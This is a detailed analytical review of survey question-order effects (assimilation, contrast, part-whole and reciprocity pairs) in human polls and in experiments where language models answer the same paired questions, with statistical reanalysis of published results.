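| Order | "Yes" to both | "Yes", then "no" | "No", then "yes" | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 38.7% | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| B first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When A came first, the model answered "yes" to it with a probability of 38.7% and then always gave the same answer to B. When B came first, the model always answered "no" to it and then "no" to A. The marginal order effects follow directly:

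- for A, 0 − 38.7 = −38.7 points
- for B, 38.7 − 0 = +38.7 points

A leads B by 38.7 points in first position. The two percentages swap in second position, so B leads A by the same amount.

The result looks unreliable because the sum of the effects was 136 points under one mapping and 19 under the other, and the joint table points to a more specific problem. The average of the two mappings puts no probability on mismatched answers, so neither mapping can have put any there. By the same reasoning, the model must have always answered "no" to B in first position under both mappings. Each marginal effect is therefore A's share of "yes" in first position, with a plus or minus sign. That share is half the sum of the effects, which is 68% under one mapping and about 9% under the other.

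The model answered "yes" to question A with a probability of 68% when one letter stood for "yes" and 9% when the other did, but its second answer matched its first completely under both mappings. A researcher who reported only the marginal order effects would describe this as a large but unstable order effect and miss the model's stable tendency to repeat its first answer.

The evidence for repetition is stronger when A comes first. In that order, the model answered A with both "yes" and "no", and its answer to B followed in both cases. When B came first, the model almost never answered "yes" to it, so we can't tell from the table whether its answer to A would have followed a "yes" too.

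#### The 2008 pair

In s1-11, where the answers were "too personally critical" and "not too personally critical", the share of "too personally critical" fell by 35 points for one question and 40 for the other when they came second. Even-handedness can't easily explain this. If the two parties start at different levels, treating them alike should raise the lower one or reduce the higher one, not lower both by similar amounts. A drop on both questions is the subtractive pattern in Moore's scheme.

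Nearly all of the effect came from one label mapping. Under that mapping the two shares fell by roughly 68 and 78 points, while under the other the shifts added up to only 3 points. Drops that large also mean that, in each order, the model had at least a 43% probability of calling the first party too critical and the second not too critical. Giving the two parties opposite answers is the reverse of copying the first answer, and it is hardly even-handed. But the effect almost disappears when A and B exchange meanings, so it is poor evidence for or against even-handedness in the model.

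Kang also ran this reciprocity pair under the respondent framing, with the model as a simulated survey respondent. The sum of the two effects rose from 74 to 89 points, and the pair was no longer saturated. Kang did not run the other two reciprocity pairs this way because they had no fixed survey year.

One of Kang's five new pairs, about a "mutual obligation", is closely related and was the only pair not saturated under the direct framing. The figures imply that the model answered "yes" to each question with a probability of at least 92% when it came first. With A first, it answered "yes" to both questions with a probability of at least 89%. With B first, it answered "yes" to B and then "no" to A with a probability of at least 84%. The model gave the two sides the same answer in one order and opposite answers in the other, so its repetition in s1-07 does not extend to every pair about what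 two sides owe each other.

### Is copying an answer the same as applying a norm?

For a pair like s1-07, copying the previous answer and even-handedness predict the same answers. Someone who says yes to unions will also say yes to businesses, whether they are strictly applying the norm of even-handedness or repeating their previous answer.

This is a problem for the human evidence too. Suppose a fraction *r* of respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question as they would have if they had heard it first. Kang shows that the marginal order effect is then

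marginal order effect of B = *r* × (share saying yes to A when first − share saying yes to B when first)

If the two shares are equal, the effect is zero. Plain repetition and the norm would therefore both produce an effect only when people prefer one party, so we can't use the missing effects in Germany and Sweden to distinguish between them.

Even the complete swap of places in s1-07 has a human counterpart. Among Americans surveyed in 2014, unions led businesses by 6.4 points (43.4% to 37.0%) when each was asked about first. When each was asked about second, businesses led by 5.3 points (43.1% to 37.8%). By the formula, about 95% of respondents would have had to repeat their first answer to produce the rise for businesses, compared with about 40% in the Clinton-Gore poll.

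But repetition does not explain human order effects in general. If the fraction who repeat were similar everywhere, the order effect would grow in proportion to the gap between the two first-position shares. Kang notes that Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested this prediction on human data in 2014 and found a correlation of only 0.04. The one-sided shifts in the Netherlands and Taiwan do not fit the formula either, since it predicts equal and opposite shifts.

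The clearest control for a model is a pair of questions with no reciprocal relation. The norm of even-handedness does not apply to such a pair, so if the second answer still follows the first, something else must be the cause. Armstrong's question pairs come closest to this control because each concerns a single subject, which leaves no two parties to treat alike. The questions in one pair, for example, are whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding.

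When Armstrong told Kang's model to answer as a helpful assistant, committing it to a "yes" on the first question made a "yes" on the second more likely in 81% of pairs. When he told it to answer as a randomly chosen adult taking an opinion survey, this happened in 12% of pairs, and in most pairs a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely. Under the survey instructions, changing the first answer changed the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 17 percentage points.

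The 81% means that this model can repeat an earlier answer without applying a norm of fairness. Kang's direct framing, which mentions no respondent, is probably closer to Armstrong's assistant instructions than to his survey instructions. The perfect repetition in s1-07 is therefore weak evidence that the model applied such a norm.

But not all models tend to carry an answer forward. Armstrong tested 19 instruction-tuned models under the survey instructions, and in 15 of them the first answer shifted the second in its own direction in fewer than half of the pairs. Across all 19, the share ranged from 12% in Kang's model to 100% in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. A reciprocity experiment on a different model could therefore easily start from the opposite tendency.

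Armstrong's pairs are an imperfect control because questions about the same subject can be related in content. Being physically demanding is a reason to call chess a sport, for example, so a model that answers "yes" to the first would have a good reason to answer "yes" to the second. A stricter test would compare each reciprocity pair with two questions on unrelated topics, matched for how often the model answers "yes" to each when it comes first.

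Reversing the wording of the second question would separate the two explanations more directly. A researcher could ask whether unions should be allowed to spend money on campaigns, then whether businesses should be forbidden from doing so. After answering "yes" to the first question, a model that repeats its answer would say "yes" again, while one that applies the norm of even-handedness would say "no", because a ban only on businesses would treat the two unequally.

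The answer letters need a similar check because Kang kept the same label mapping throughout each conversation. A model that repeated the letter A would have produced the same data as one that repeated the opinion "yes". If the mapping changed between the two questions, a model could repeat the letter or the opinion, but not both.

The reversal that Armstrong found also makes the survey instructions useful for the next test. In Kang's model, these instructions usually push the second answer away from the first. If a reciprocity pair still produced matching answers under them, but comparable pairs of unrelated questions did not, a general tendency to repeat answers would be an unlikely explanation, and a norm of equal treatment would be a serious candidate.

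## Do models show part-whole effects?

A norm of equal treatment does not apply to a part-whole pair. Marriage is one part of life, so a person who answers questions about both has to decide how much the marriage should count in the answer about life. Early American surveys gave contradictory results. Turner reported assimilation in 1984. People rated their general happiness higher after a question about their marriage than after one about their finances, probably because most people rate their marriages highly. Schuman and Presser found the opposite effect, called contrast. In their 1979 survey, 52.4% of married people called themselves "very happy" with life when the general question came first, but only 38.1% did so after a question about their marriage, a marginal order effect of −14.3 points. Yet about two-thirds of these married people called their marriages very happy.

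### Dating and happiness

In *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) investigated when each effect occurs. In their experiments, published in a journal in 1988, they asked students about dating instead of marriage. In the first, 180 students at the University of Illinois filled in a 15-item questionnaire that included "How happy are you with life in general?" and "How happy are you with your dating?", both on a scale from 1 to 11.

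The questionnaire had three versions. One asked the general question first. Another put the dating question at the end of the first page and the general question at the start of the next, so nothing suggested that they belonged together. The third also asked about dating first, but a joint introduction said the questions were about "two areas of life that may be important for people's overall well-being", dating and life in general. The introduction presented the questions as a pair without telling students to avoid repeating themselves. But because it called life in general an "area" alongside dating, it may have suggested to students that "life in general" meant life apart from dating.

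The table gives the correlation between the two answers in each version. A second experiment, also with 180 students, used a question about the number of dates in a typical month instead of the one about happiness with dating.

| Specific question | General question first | Specific question first | Specific first, with joint introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness with dating | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
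| Number of dates a month | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Dating had little or no relation to overall happiness when the general question came first, but a strong relation when the dating question came first. Introducing the two questions jointly removed most of this increase. The average ratings did not change significantly in either experiment, so a researcher who looked only at marginal order effects would have missed the change in the relation.

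The second experiment also ruled out the simpler explanation that students in the first had ticked the same number twice because the two scales were identical. In the second, one answer was a number of dates and the other a rating, yet the correlation rose even more.

The evidence that the joint introduction lowers the correlation is weaker in the first experiment than in the second. With about 60 students per version, the first experiment's drop from 0.55 to 0.26 is significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes that the correlation could only fall. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The second experiment's drop from 0.66 to 0.15 is significant in either test.

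### Easy to recall, or already said

Strack and colleagues explain the results with two opposing processes. The first is accessibility, meaning how easily a piece of information comes to mind. People can't review their whole lives before rating them, so they use what they happen to think of. A question about dating makes them think of dating, which then counts for more when they judge their life as a whole.

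The second process comes from the rules of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. Speakers try to be informative, so they avoid repeating what their listeners already know. If a friend asks how your wife is and then how your family is, you will probably answer the second question by talking about your children. If the friend asks about your work first instead, "family" includes your wife. Similarly, people who see two survey questions as one conversation may take "life in general" to mean the parts of life the first question didn't cover. Schuman and Presser had called this subtraction, and researchers have sometimes used the same idea to explain order effects in questions about abortion.

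A third experiment tested the conversational rule with two questions that were not a part and a whole. Forty students in Mannheim, Germany, rated how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives. The two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the questions had no introduction, and 0.59 when an introduction presented happiness and satisfaction as two aspects of well-being. People apparently looked for a difference between two nearly synonymous questions once they had a reason to think the researcher intended one. Each group had only 20 students, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

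Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless brought these ideas together in 1992 in the inclusion/exclusion model. According to the model, a person judging something forms a mental picture of it and another of a standard to compare it with. Information that comes to mind easily can go into either picture. Assimilation results when people include the information in their picture of the thing they are judging, and contrast results when they exclude it and use it as the standard.

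Schwarz and Bless tested this with political scandals. After thinking about politicians involved in a scandal, people trusted politicians in general less, because that group includes the ones in the scandal. But they trusted other individual politicians more. One politician can't be part of another, so the ones in the scandal could only serve as a standard of comparison, which made the others seem more honest.

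When a question about relationships comes before one about life as a whole, the model predicts that people will include their relationships in the general answer if nothing links the two questions, and exclude them if the questions seem to form a pair. Schwarz, Strack and Mai added an exception in 1991. If several specific questions come before the general one, people may take the general question as a request to sum up and include all the areas they have just discussed, even though the questions clearly belong together.

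### Cohen's *q* and the failed replication

In the 1991 experiment, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation was 0.32 with the general question first and 0.67 with the relationship question first. Researchers measure such a change with Cohen's *q*, the difference between two correlations after each has gone through Fisher's transformation:

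*z*(*r*) = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

*q* = *z*(*r* with the specific question first) − *z*(*r* with the general question first)

The transformation stretches the scale near 1 and −1, where a small change in a correlation means more. For example, a rise from 0 to 0.35 gives a *q* of 0.37, while an equal rise from 0.60 to 0.95 gives 1.14. The transformation also makes the sampling error depend almost entirely on the number of people rather than on the correlation.

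For the 1991 data, *z*(0.67) is 0.811 and *z*(0.32) is 0.332, so *q* is 0.48. A positive *q* means that the correlation was higher when the specific question came first. With 50 people per order, the standard error is √(1/47 + 1/47), or 0.21, and the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.88, which includes both very small and very large effects. The same formula gives *q* values of 0.46 and 0.91 for the two dating experiments.

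Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018 that repeated 28 psychology experiments in many countries, tested the relationship questions on a far larger scale. The correlation was 0.44 with the general question first and 0.38 with the relationship question first, which gives 0.400 − 0.472 = −0.07. The interval runs from −0.12 to −0.02, so the effect was significant but small, and in the opposite direction to the 1991 study's. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to repeat that study and classes it as failed.

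The failure was spread across many samples rather than confined to a few odd ones. The reported test statistic implies about 7,000 people, and the percentages imply 59 samples, so the average sample was slightly larger than the original one. If the true value were 0.48, more than half of the samples should have shown a significant effect. Only 3% did, and 5% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, which is close to what chance alone would produce.

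Chance is also a poor explanation for the original result. If the true value were −0.07, fewer than 1 in 200 experiments with 100 people would produce a value of 0.48 or higher. Either researchers had run other, unpublished experiments, or the people or the procedure differed in some way.

The conversational account offers one such difference. Strack and colleagues had warned that placing the two questions back to back, or giving them the same answer format, could make people see them as a pair and so weaken assimilation. That could explain a small negative *q*. But the account predicts a rise when people see the questions as separate and no rise when they see them as a pair, so it can fit almost any result unless researchers control or measure how people see them. The two-order comparison in Many Labs 2 leaves out the joint introduction, which was valuable because it controlled this.

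The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, cites a 2005 meta-analysis he wrote with Shigehiro Oishi, which also found that earlier questions had only a small effect on life-satisfaction ratings and that the pattern varied between studies. Schimmack is a critic of Schwarz's work, so he is not neutral, but the large replication also supports a small effect.

### Relationship and life satisfaction in GPT-3.5

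In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave the relationship questions to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI released in 2022 and has since withdrawn. This was one of 14 experiments they took from Many Labs 2. They ran the survey 520 times in each order at the default temperature of 1.0, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The prompts did not describe a particular respondent.

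Each prompt contained the survey, instructions for filling in the blanks, and a checklist that repeated the instructions. The checklist for this experiment at first gave the wrong number of questions (three instead of two), so Park and colleagues corrected it and collected the data again.

| Source of the answers | Correlation, general question first | Correlation, specific question first | Cohen's *q* | 95% interval |
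|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1991 | 0.32 | 0.67 | +0.48 | 0.07 to 0.88 |
| People, Many Labs 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5, Park and colleagues | −0.446 | −0.490 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.07 |

The last row reverses the sign that Park and colleagues printed. They report a *q* of +0.06, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, but their own correlations give that value only if the specific-first correlation is subtracted from the general-first one:

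−0.480 − (−0.536) = +0.056

Subtracting in the other direction, as the human studies do, gives −0.056. The mistake is easy to make because both correlations are negative. The correlation with the specific question first, −0.490, is lower but shows a stronger relation because it is further from zero. The difference is not significant either way.

With the sign corrected, the model's *q* is almost identical to the one from Many Labs 2, but its interval is too wide to show that GPT-3.5 reproduced the human result, including its unexpected direction. With 520 runs per order, an effect as small as the one in Many Labs 2 would reach significance only about one time in five. The interval does exclude the original study's 0.48.

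GPT-3.5's correlations do not match those found in people. In both human studies, people who were happier with their relationships were also happier with their lives, whichever question came first, but in GPT-3.5 a higher relationship rating went with a lower life rating. With the general question first, the model's correlation differs from the one in Many Labs 2 by 0.95 on the same scale as *q*, about 17 times the difference between the model's two orders.

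This matters more than the missing order effect because both explanations of the human results assume that the two ratings are positively related. A good relationship makes a life better, so including it in the life rating should raise the correlation and leaving it out should lower it. Neither process explains why a model would rate life as a whole low in a run where it rated the relationship high. Even the joint introduction, which encouraged people to leave dating out, lowered the correlations only to 0.26 and 0.15.

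The negative correlation is also evidence of a strong context effect, even though question order made no significant difference. Repeated runs of one prompt do not come from different people, so the correlation would be close to zero if the first answer had no influence on the second. The squared correlations are 0.20 and 0.24, so the first answer accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the second. This influence was present in both orders, so comparing them cancels most of it.

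The negative relation resembles what Armstrong found in most models under survey instructions, but a correlation doesn't show how far apart the answers were. If half the runs answered 6 then 7 and the other half answered 7 then 6, the correlation would be −1 even though every run described a fairly satisfied person. The model may have been avoiding repeating a number rather than describing people who were happy in their relationships but unhappy with their lives.

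Another reason for caution is that Park and colleagues presented the two questions together. In the dating experiments, a page break separated the questions, so students who answered the general question first had not yet seen the one about dating. GPT-3.5 had the relationship question in its input in both orders, so their experiment did not test whether mentioning a relationship changes the answer about life.

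### The "correct answer" effect

The relationship experiment was one of eight that Park and colleagues could analyse. In the other six, nearly every run gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on, leaving too little variation for the planned tests. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste or opinion as uniformly as if they had a correct answer. Their threshold for the effect was at least 99% of runs giving the same answer, which they acknowledge is arbitrary. The same problem appeared as saturation in Kang's newer model.

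In one experiment, the choice was between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. The response was the kiss in all 520 runs, compared with 51% of people in Many Labs 2. In another, the question was whether it was permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. The answer was no in all 1,030 runs, while 17% of people said yes.

Some of the agreement between runs came from the order of the options. When Park and colleagues asked the model for its political orientation on a seven-point scale, it chose the last option, "strongly conservative", in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the list, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, in 99.3% of runs. They repeated this check on nine near-unanimous answers. For six of them, the model still gave the same answer in at least 90% of runs.

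Telling the model to answer as different people did not restore the variation in the one case Park and colleagues tested. They gave it the trolley question another 982 times, each time telling it to respond as a person with a randomly chosen gender, age, religion, ethnicity and level of education. The model still answered every time that pushing the man was impermissible.

The answer to the political question also had a small effect on later answers. After describing its politics, the model rated how relevant 15 considerations were to moral judgment, on a six-point scale. In runs where it had answered "strongly liberal", harm averaged 4.02 and purity 2.88. In runs where it had answered "strongly conservative", the averages were 3.84 and 3.07. Human liberals and conservatives differ in the same directions, so the later answers moved toward the political label already given. However, the reversed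 list of options was also in the prompt, so the label may not have been the only cause. In another survey, the same model's later answers moved away from an earlier answer.

Low variation in answers can distort results even when it doesn't prevent the analysis. In an experiment on gifts, people rated the giver of an expensive scarf as more generous than the giver of a cheap coat, even though the coat cost more. The gap was 0.89 points on the rating scale in Many Labs 2 and 1.98 points in GPT-3.5, about twice as large. But the usual measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the gap by the spread of the answers, and GPT-3.5's answers hardly varied. Its *d* was therefore 9.25, about twelve times the 0.78 for people.

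### Which human result should a model match?

Park and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's results with those of both the original studies and Many Labs 2. In the eight experiments they could analyse, GPT-3.5 matched three of the original results and three of the Many Labs 2 results, but not the same three. People in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the eight original results.

The two standards can give opposite results. In a 1993 experiment by Eldar Shafir, people decided a custody case between an average parent and one with both very good and very bad qualities. Some chose which parent should get custody, and 64% of them picked the extreme parent. Others chose which parent should be denied custody, and 55% of them also picked the extreme parent. In Many Labs 2, which tested thousands of people, the figures were 45.5% and 47.6%, both below half. GPT-3.5's figures were 95.8% and 100%, which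 match the original finding but not the replication.

A match of this kind could have several causes, including that the model learned from text about the original experiment. The same is true for part-whole pairs. The relationship experiment had been in print for three decades when Park and colleagues ran their test, so if a model produced a *q* near 0.48, it might be repeating published results rather than reproducing the way people answer.

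Counting significant results can't settle whether models show part-whole effects either. Park and colleagues recorded the relationship experiment as a failure to match Many Labs 2 because the human effect was significant and the model's was not, even though the two values of *q* were nearly equal. Another experiment tested whether reading about orderly events makes people pursue their goals. They counted it as a match because neither the people in Many Labs 2 nor the model showed a significant effect. When a human effect is close to zero, such verdicts depend heavily on sample size.

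The best-supported human finding is the positive correlation of about 0.4, which appeared in both orders in a sample of thousands. A model that doesn't reproduce it fails to match people in either order. The effect of order is a much less certain standard. The joint introduction may be a better test than order alone, but the human evidence for it comes from small groups of students and needs a large replication.

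The version that asks for the number of dates would be the most informative to try on a current model. It would need a varied set of personas, and the prompts would have to be sequential so that the general question could come before any mention of dating. A model that only repeated its last number would show a high correlation between two ratings, but not between a number of dates and a rating. If the correlation rose when dating came first and fell again with the joint introduction, the model would be behaving as the students did in 1987, and repetition could not easily explain the result.

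## Do models show assimilation and contrast between comparable questions?

Two survey questions can be about comparable things, such as two politicians, two groups or two reasons for the same act, rather than about a whole and one of its parts, such as life and marriage. When the things are comparable, the first question can give people something to compare the second with, or remind them of something the two share. Experiments on people have found assimilation in some of these pairs and contrast in others, so a model that always shifts its answers in the same direction can't match the human results.

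### Three more polls from Moore

The Clinton and Gore poll was one of four in Moore's 2002 paper. The other three illustrate his remaining patterns.

| Share who agreed that... | First position | Second position | Marginal order effect | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newt Gingrich is honest and trustworthy | 41% | 33% | −8 | Contrast |
| Bob Dole is honest and trustworthy | 60% | 64% | +4 | |
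| many or almost all white people dislike black people | 41% | 53% | +12 | Additive |
| many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% | +10 | |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 64% | 52% | −12 | Subtractive |
| Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible | 45% | 33% | −12 | |

Moreira and Wichert reprint these percentages but attach each second-position figure to the wrong question. Their table for Clinton and Gore has the same mistake, which is clear from Wang and Busemeyer's description of that poll. The table above matches each figure to the correct question.

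Each poll had just over 1,000 respondents, or about 500 per question order. With groups of that size, chance rarely produces a difference of more than 6 points. Five of the six shifts are larger than that, but Dole's 4-point gain is smaller, so we can be more confident that the comparison hurt Gingrich than that it helped Dole.

The inclusion/exclusion model predicts contrast when people use one politician as a standard for judging another. This prediction fits the results for Gingrich and Dole but not for Clinton and Gore, unless people thought of the president and vice-president as one team and let their opinion of each carry over to the other. This explanation is plausible, but it was made to fit a known result.

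The racial questions are a useful test for models because repeating the first answer can't produce the human result. Repetition would pull the two percentages together by raising one and lowering the other. In the human results both rose, probably because the first question made people think about racial hostility in general. Rose and Jackson were both banned from baseball after gambling scandals, so a second question about a banned player may similarly have drawn attention to the ban itself, although we can't confirm this from the percentages.

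### Two reasons for an abortion

In 1979, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether a pregnant woman should be able to get a legal abortion "if she is married and does not want any more children". When this question came first, 60.7% said yes, compared with 48.1% when it followed a question about abortion where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Support for abortion in the case of a serious defect hardly changed with order (84.0% and 83.0%).

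Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in 14 samples from 12 countries. The table shows how much more support there was for abortion after a likely birth defect than for abortion for the married woman when each question came first. It also shows how answers about the married woman changed with question order.

| Sample | Lead of the birth-defect reason | Married woman, first → second | Change |
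|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Gallup | 7.9 | 65.0 → 54.8 | −10.2* |
| United States, TESS | 12.9 | 56.3 → 50.8 | −5.5 |
| Canada | 7.9 | 80.1 → 72.1 | −8.0* |
| Netherlands | 18.7 | 72.7 → 60.8 | −11.9* |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 | 76.8 → 64.1 | −12.7* |
| Iceland | 8.9 | 86.2 → 75.8 | −10.4* |
| Germany, first sample | 11.3 | 80.2 → 59.6 | −20.6* |
| Germany, second sample | 11.7 | 77.7 → 56.9 | −20.8* |
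| Portugal | 22.0 | 66.4 → 52.0 | −14.4* |
| Taiwan | 16.7 | 77.3 → 66.3 | −11.0* |
| Japan | 25.8 | 41.2 → 42.9 | +1.7 |
| Denmark | −0.1 | 91.5 → 81.6 | −9.9* |
| Norway | 0.0 | 85.9 → 75.2 | −10.7* |
| Sweden | 1.9 | 93.4 → 90.0 | −3.4* |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.)

Support for the married woman fell in 13 of the 14 samples, significantly in 12. The birth-defect answer changed significantly only in Norway, where it rose by 3.5 points. This pattern is one of the most reliable order effects in survey research. It is also hard to reproduce, because a model would have to change one answer moderately and leave the other alone.

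Researchers have offered two explanations. One is subtraction, in which people who have just answered about birth defects assume that the married woman must have some other reason, and fewer of them accept the remaining reasons. The other is perceptual contrast. Not wanting more children may seem a weak reason after a serious medical one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber found evidence against subtraction in 1985, when they asked people to explain their answers about the married woman and nobody mentioned birth defects.

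Both explanations require people to find the birth-defect reason more compelling. But the effect still appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where the two reasons had about equal support, and did not appear in Japan, where the birth-defect reason had its largest lead. Across the 14 samples, the correlation between the lead and the size of the drop is about −0.07, so the lead does not predict how much question order matters.

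Stark and colleagues conclude that the Scandinavian results challenge both explanations. The challenge may be weaker than it looks, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how compelling people find a reason. A Dane could accept both reasons but think one much stronger, and comparing them directly might then lead that person to say no to the weaker one. The Japanese result is harder to explain this way.

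### Rating one's own party and the other party

A more recent experiment by the polling company YouGov also tested whether presentation matters. In *How does question order impact survey responses?* (Jones, 2024), 2,000 American adults rated the Democratic and Republican parties on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Half saw one party per screen and half saw both on the same screen, with the order of the parties randomised in each format. The analysis included only people who supported or leaned toward a party.

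When the parties appeared on separate screens, people rated their own party about half a point lower if they had rated the other party first. Jones resampled the data 10,000 times to check this against chance, and the effect never reversed. People rated the other party slightly higher after rating their own, but not significantly. The drop in own-party ratings was larger among Republicans than among Democrats, and larger among people who only leaned toward a party than among firm supporters.

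Most people dislike the other party, so judging it first lowered their opinion of their own. Jones compares this to the norm of reciprocity in the question about Communist reporters. People who have just judged their opponents harshly may feel they should be less generous to their own side.

Order made no significant difference when both parties were on one screen, although the two ratings may still have influenced each other, as in battery prompting. Separate screens are closer to sequential prompting, so a model that behaved like these respondents would show an order effect in sequential mode and little or none in a battery. None of the model experiments described below compares the two modes.

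### The same kinds of pair in Kang's model

Kang's 18 question pairs include the Clinton-Gore pair and the two questions about racial dislike. Two others, from 1995 and 1979, are probably the Gingrich-Dole poll and the abortion experiment, but Kang's paper doesn't print their wording. The 1995 match is less certain because Kang classes that pair as "consistency", whereas people's answers about Gingrich and Dole showed contrast.

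The paper calls the questions in each pair A and B. In the copy with British names, A is about Blair and B is about Brown. The copy keeps the structure of the original, so in the original A must be about Clinton and B about Gore.

| Pair | Shifts in people | Shifts in the model, direct framing | Total shift under each label mapping | Total shift, respondent framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | +7, −8 | −28, +46 | 56 and 92 | 57 |
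| 1995 pair (probably Gingrich and Dole) | −8, +4 | +48, +50 | 96 and 100 | 11 |
| "Many" white people, "many" black people | +12, +10 | −22, +19 | 1 and 82 | 65 |
| 1979 pair (probably abortion) | −13, −1 | −1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 100 |

All figures are in percentage points. Each total is the sum of the absolute values of the two shifts. For the racial pair, Kang records the share answering "a few", so the signs here are reversed to match the human figures.

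#### Clinton and Gore

The two shifts reduced Gore's advantage over Clinton by 15 points among people but increased it by 74 points in the model, a change about five times as large.

The average of the two label mappings combines two different results. Half of 56 is 28 and half of 92 is 46, which are exactly the sizes of the two average shifts. The simplest explanation is that only the answer about Clinton changed under one mapping and only the answer about Gore under the other. Kang's figures for how often the two answers disagreed then show what the model most often did:

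- When A stood for "yes", it said yes to both men if Clinton came first. If Gore came first, it said yes to Gore and then no to Clinton.
- When B stood for "yes", it said no to both men if Gore came first. If Clinton came first, it said no to Clinton and then yes to Gore.

Neither mapping produced the pair of opposite shifts that appears in the average. The letters determined which answer changed, but under both mappings the second answer moved away from the first, in Gore's favour. This consistent contrast is better evidence of a mismatch with people than the averages alone would be.

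The contrast did not appear when the names were changed to Blair and Brown. The average shifts were +49 for Blair and −31 for Brown, and nearly all of the effect came from one mapping. Under that mapping, the model almost always answered no for Blair when he came first, but yes when he followed a "yes" for Brown. This is assimilation, as in the human poll about Clinton and Gore, though the shift for Blair was more than 90 points.

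#### The 1995 pair

Here both answers shifted toward "yes" by about 50 points. If the pair is Gingrich and Dole, this can't match the human result, in which one politician's rating fell and the other's rose. The label mapping made little difference to the total.

However, the framing and the names made a large difference. When Kang asked for the answers of an average American in 1995, the total shift fell from 98 points to 11. The copy with different names showed no order effect under the direct framing but a total shift of 47 points under the respondent framing. Someone who ran this pair only once could therefore conclude that the model is extremely sensitive to order or almost unaffected by it.

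#### Racial dislike

Both percentages rose among people, but in the model one fell and the other rose by a similar amount. The model would produce this pattern if it repeated its first answer. Whatever the cause, the model did not show the general rise in perceived hostility that people showed.

This mismatch depends heavily on which letter stood for which answer. When A stood for "a few", question order made almost no difference. When A stood for "many", the two shifts were about 43 and 38 points. The questions also differed slightly from Gallup's, which offered "almost all" as a third answer. We can conclude only that neither mapping reproduced the human pattern.

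#### The 1979 pair

Under the direct framing, order hardly affected the answers with either mapping. Under the respondent framing, the two shifts added up to 100 points. The model's two answers always matched in one order and always differed in the other.

If this is the abortion pair, the human effect of about 13 points lies between these extremes. An instruction to answer as an average American of 1979 produced an order effect, but it was about eight times too large. Kang's paper doesn't break down the total by question or mapping, so it doesn't show whether the same answer flipped under both mappings, as a one-sided human effect would require, or different answers flipped under each.

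#### Pairs that were new to the model

Kang's invented questions avoid the problem with letters because the answers were "yes" and "no". There are no human results to compare them with, but they show whether the model tends toward assimilation or contrast. In the pair about two job applicants, order made no difference for the applicant with a two-year employment gap. The applicant who had changed jobs often was 56 points less likely to get an interview when that question came second. The model usually said yes to this applicant when asked about them first, but no after saying yes to the other applicant, which is contrast.

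Kang had expected consistency from this pair and nine others. Consistency requires the two answers to shift in opposite directions, which happened in only two of the ten pairs, Clinton-Gore and Blair-Brown, and the answers for Clinton and Gore moved apart instead of together. Question order changes the model's answers in many pairs, but the direction of the change can't be predicted from the kind of pair.

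### An affordable-housing experiment with people and eight models

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test in which people and models answered the same questions in both orders. The human data came from 843 Americans who had rated their support for affordable housing an eighth of a mile and two miles from home, on a scale from 1 to 4. Each distance had its own block of eight questions, and the blocks came in random order. Cai and colleagues then gave the questionnaire to eight open-weight models as simulated respondents. They split each model's 720 runs evenly among combinations of party, housing situation and question order.

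People's support was 0.465 points lower for the nearby project, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters. The main test was whether models would reproduce this owner-renter difference, which is negative when proximity lowers owners' support more than renters'. The last column below shows how much the estimate changed when the nearby project came first instead of second.

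| Respondents | Owner-renter difference (95% interval) | Change with order |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.285 (−0.385 to −0.179) | +0.036 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.242 (−0.302 to −0.183) | +0.367 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.050 (−0.096 to −0.006) | 0.100 in size |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.133 (+0.013 to +0.250) | 0.367 in size |
| Mistral 7B | −0.069 (−0.121 to −0.013) | 0.163 in size |

The change was statistically significant in all four models after correction for multiple tests, but not in people (95% interval from −0.169 to +0.235).

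Qwen 2.5 14B was the only model close enough to people to meet the study's standard of equivalence, but that match depends on averaging the two orders. Since each order had the same number of runs, the model's estimated difference between homeowners and renters must have been about −0.06 when the nearby project came first and −0.43 when it came second. The first figure is close to zero, and the second is about one and a half times the difference among real people.

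Averaging across question orders hid an even larger difference in Qwen 2.5 7B. The overall effect of distance was close to zero (+0.029), but the effect differed by 0.897 points between orders. Simulated support for the nearby project must therefore have been about 0.4 points lower than for the distant one in one order and almost 0.5 points higher in the other.

Cai and colleagues warn that they did not compare order sensitivity directly between models and people. Finding a significant change in a model but not in people doesn't prove that the model is more sensitive. The human interval is wide enough to include changes as large as those in Gemma and Mistral, in either direction, but it excludes a change of 0.367. The difference between Qwen 2.5 14B and people is more than two and a half standard errors by a rough calculation from the published intervals, which suggests that this model was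 more sensitive on this measure.

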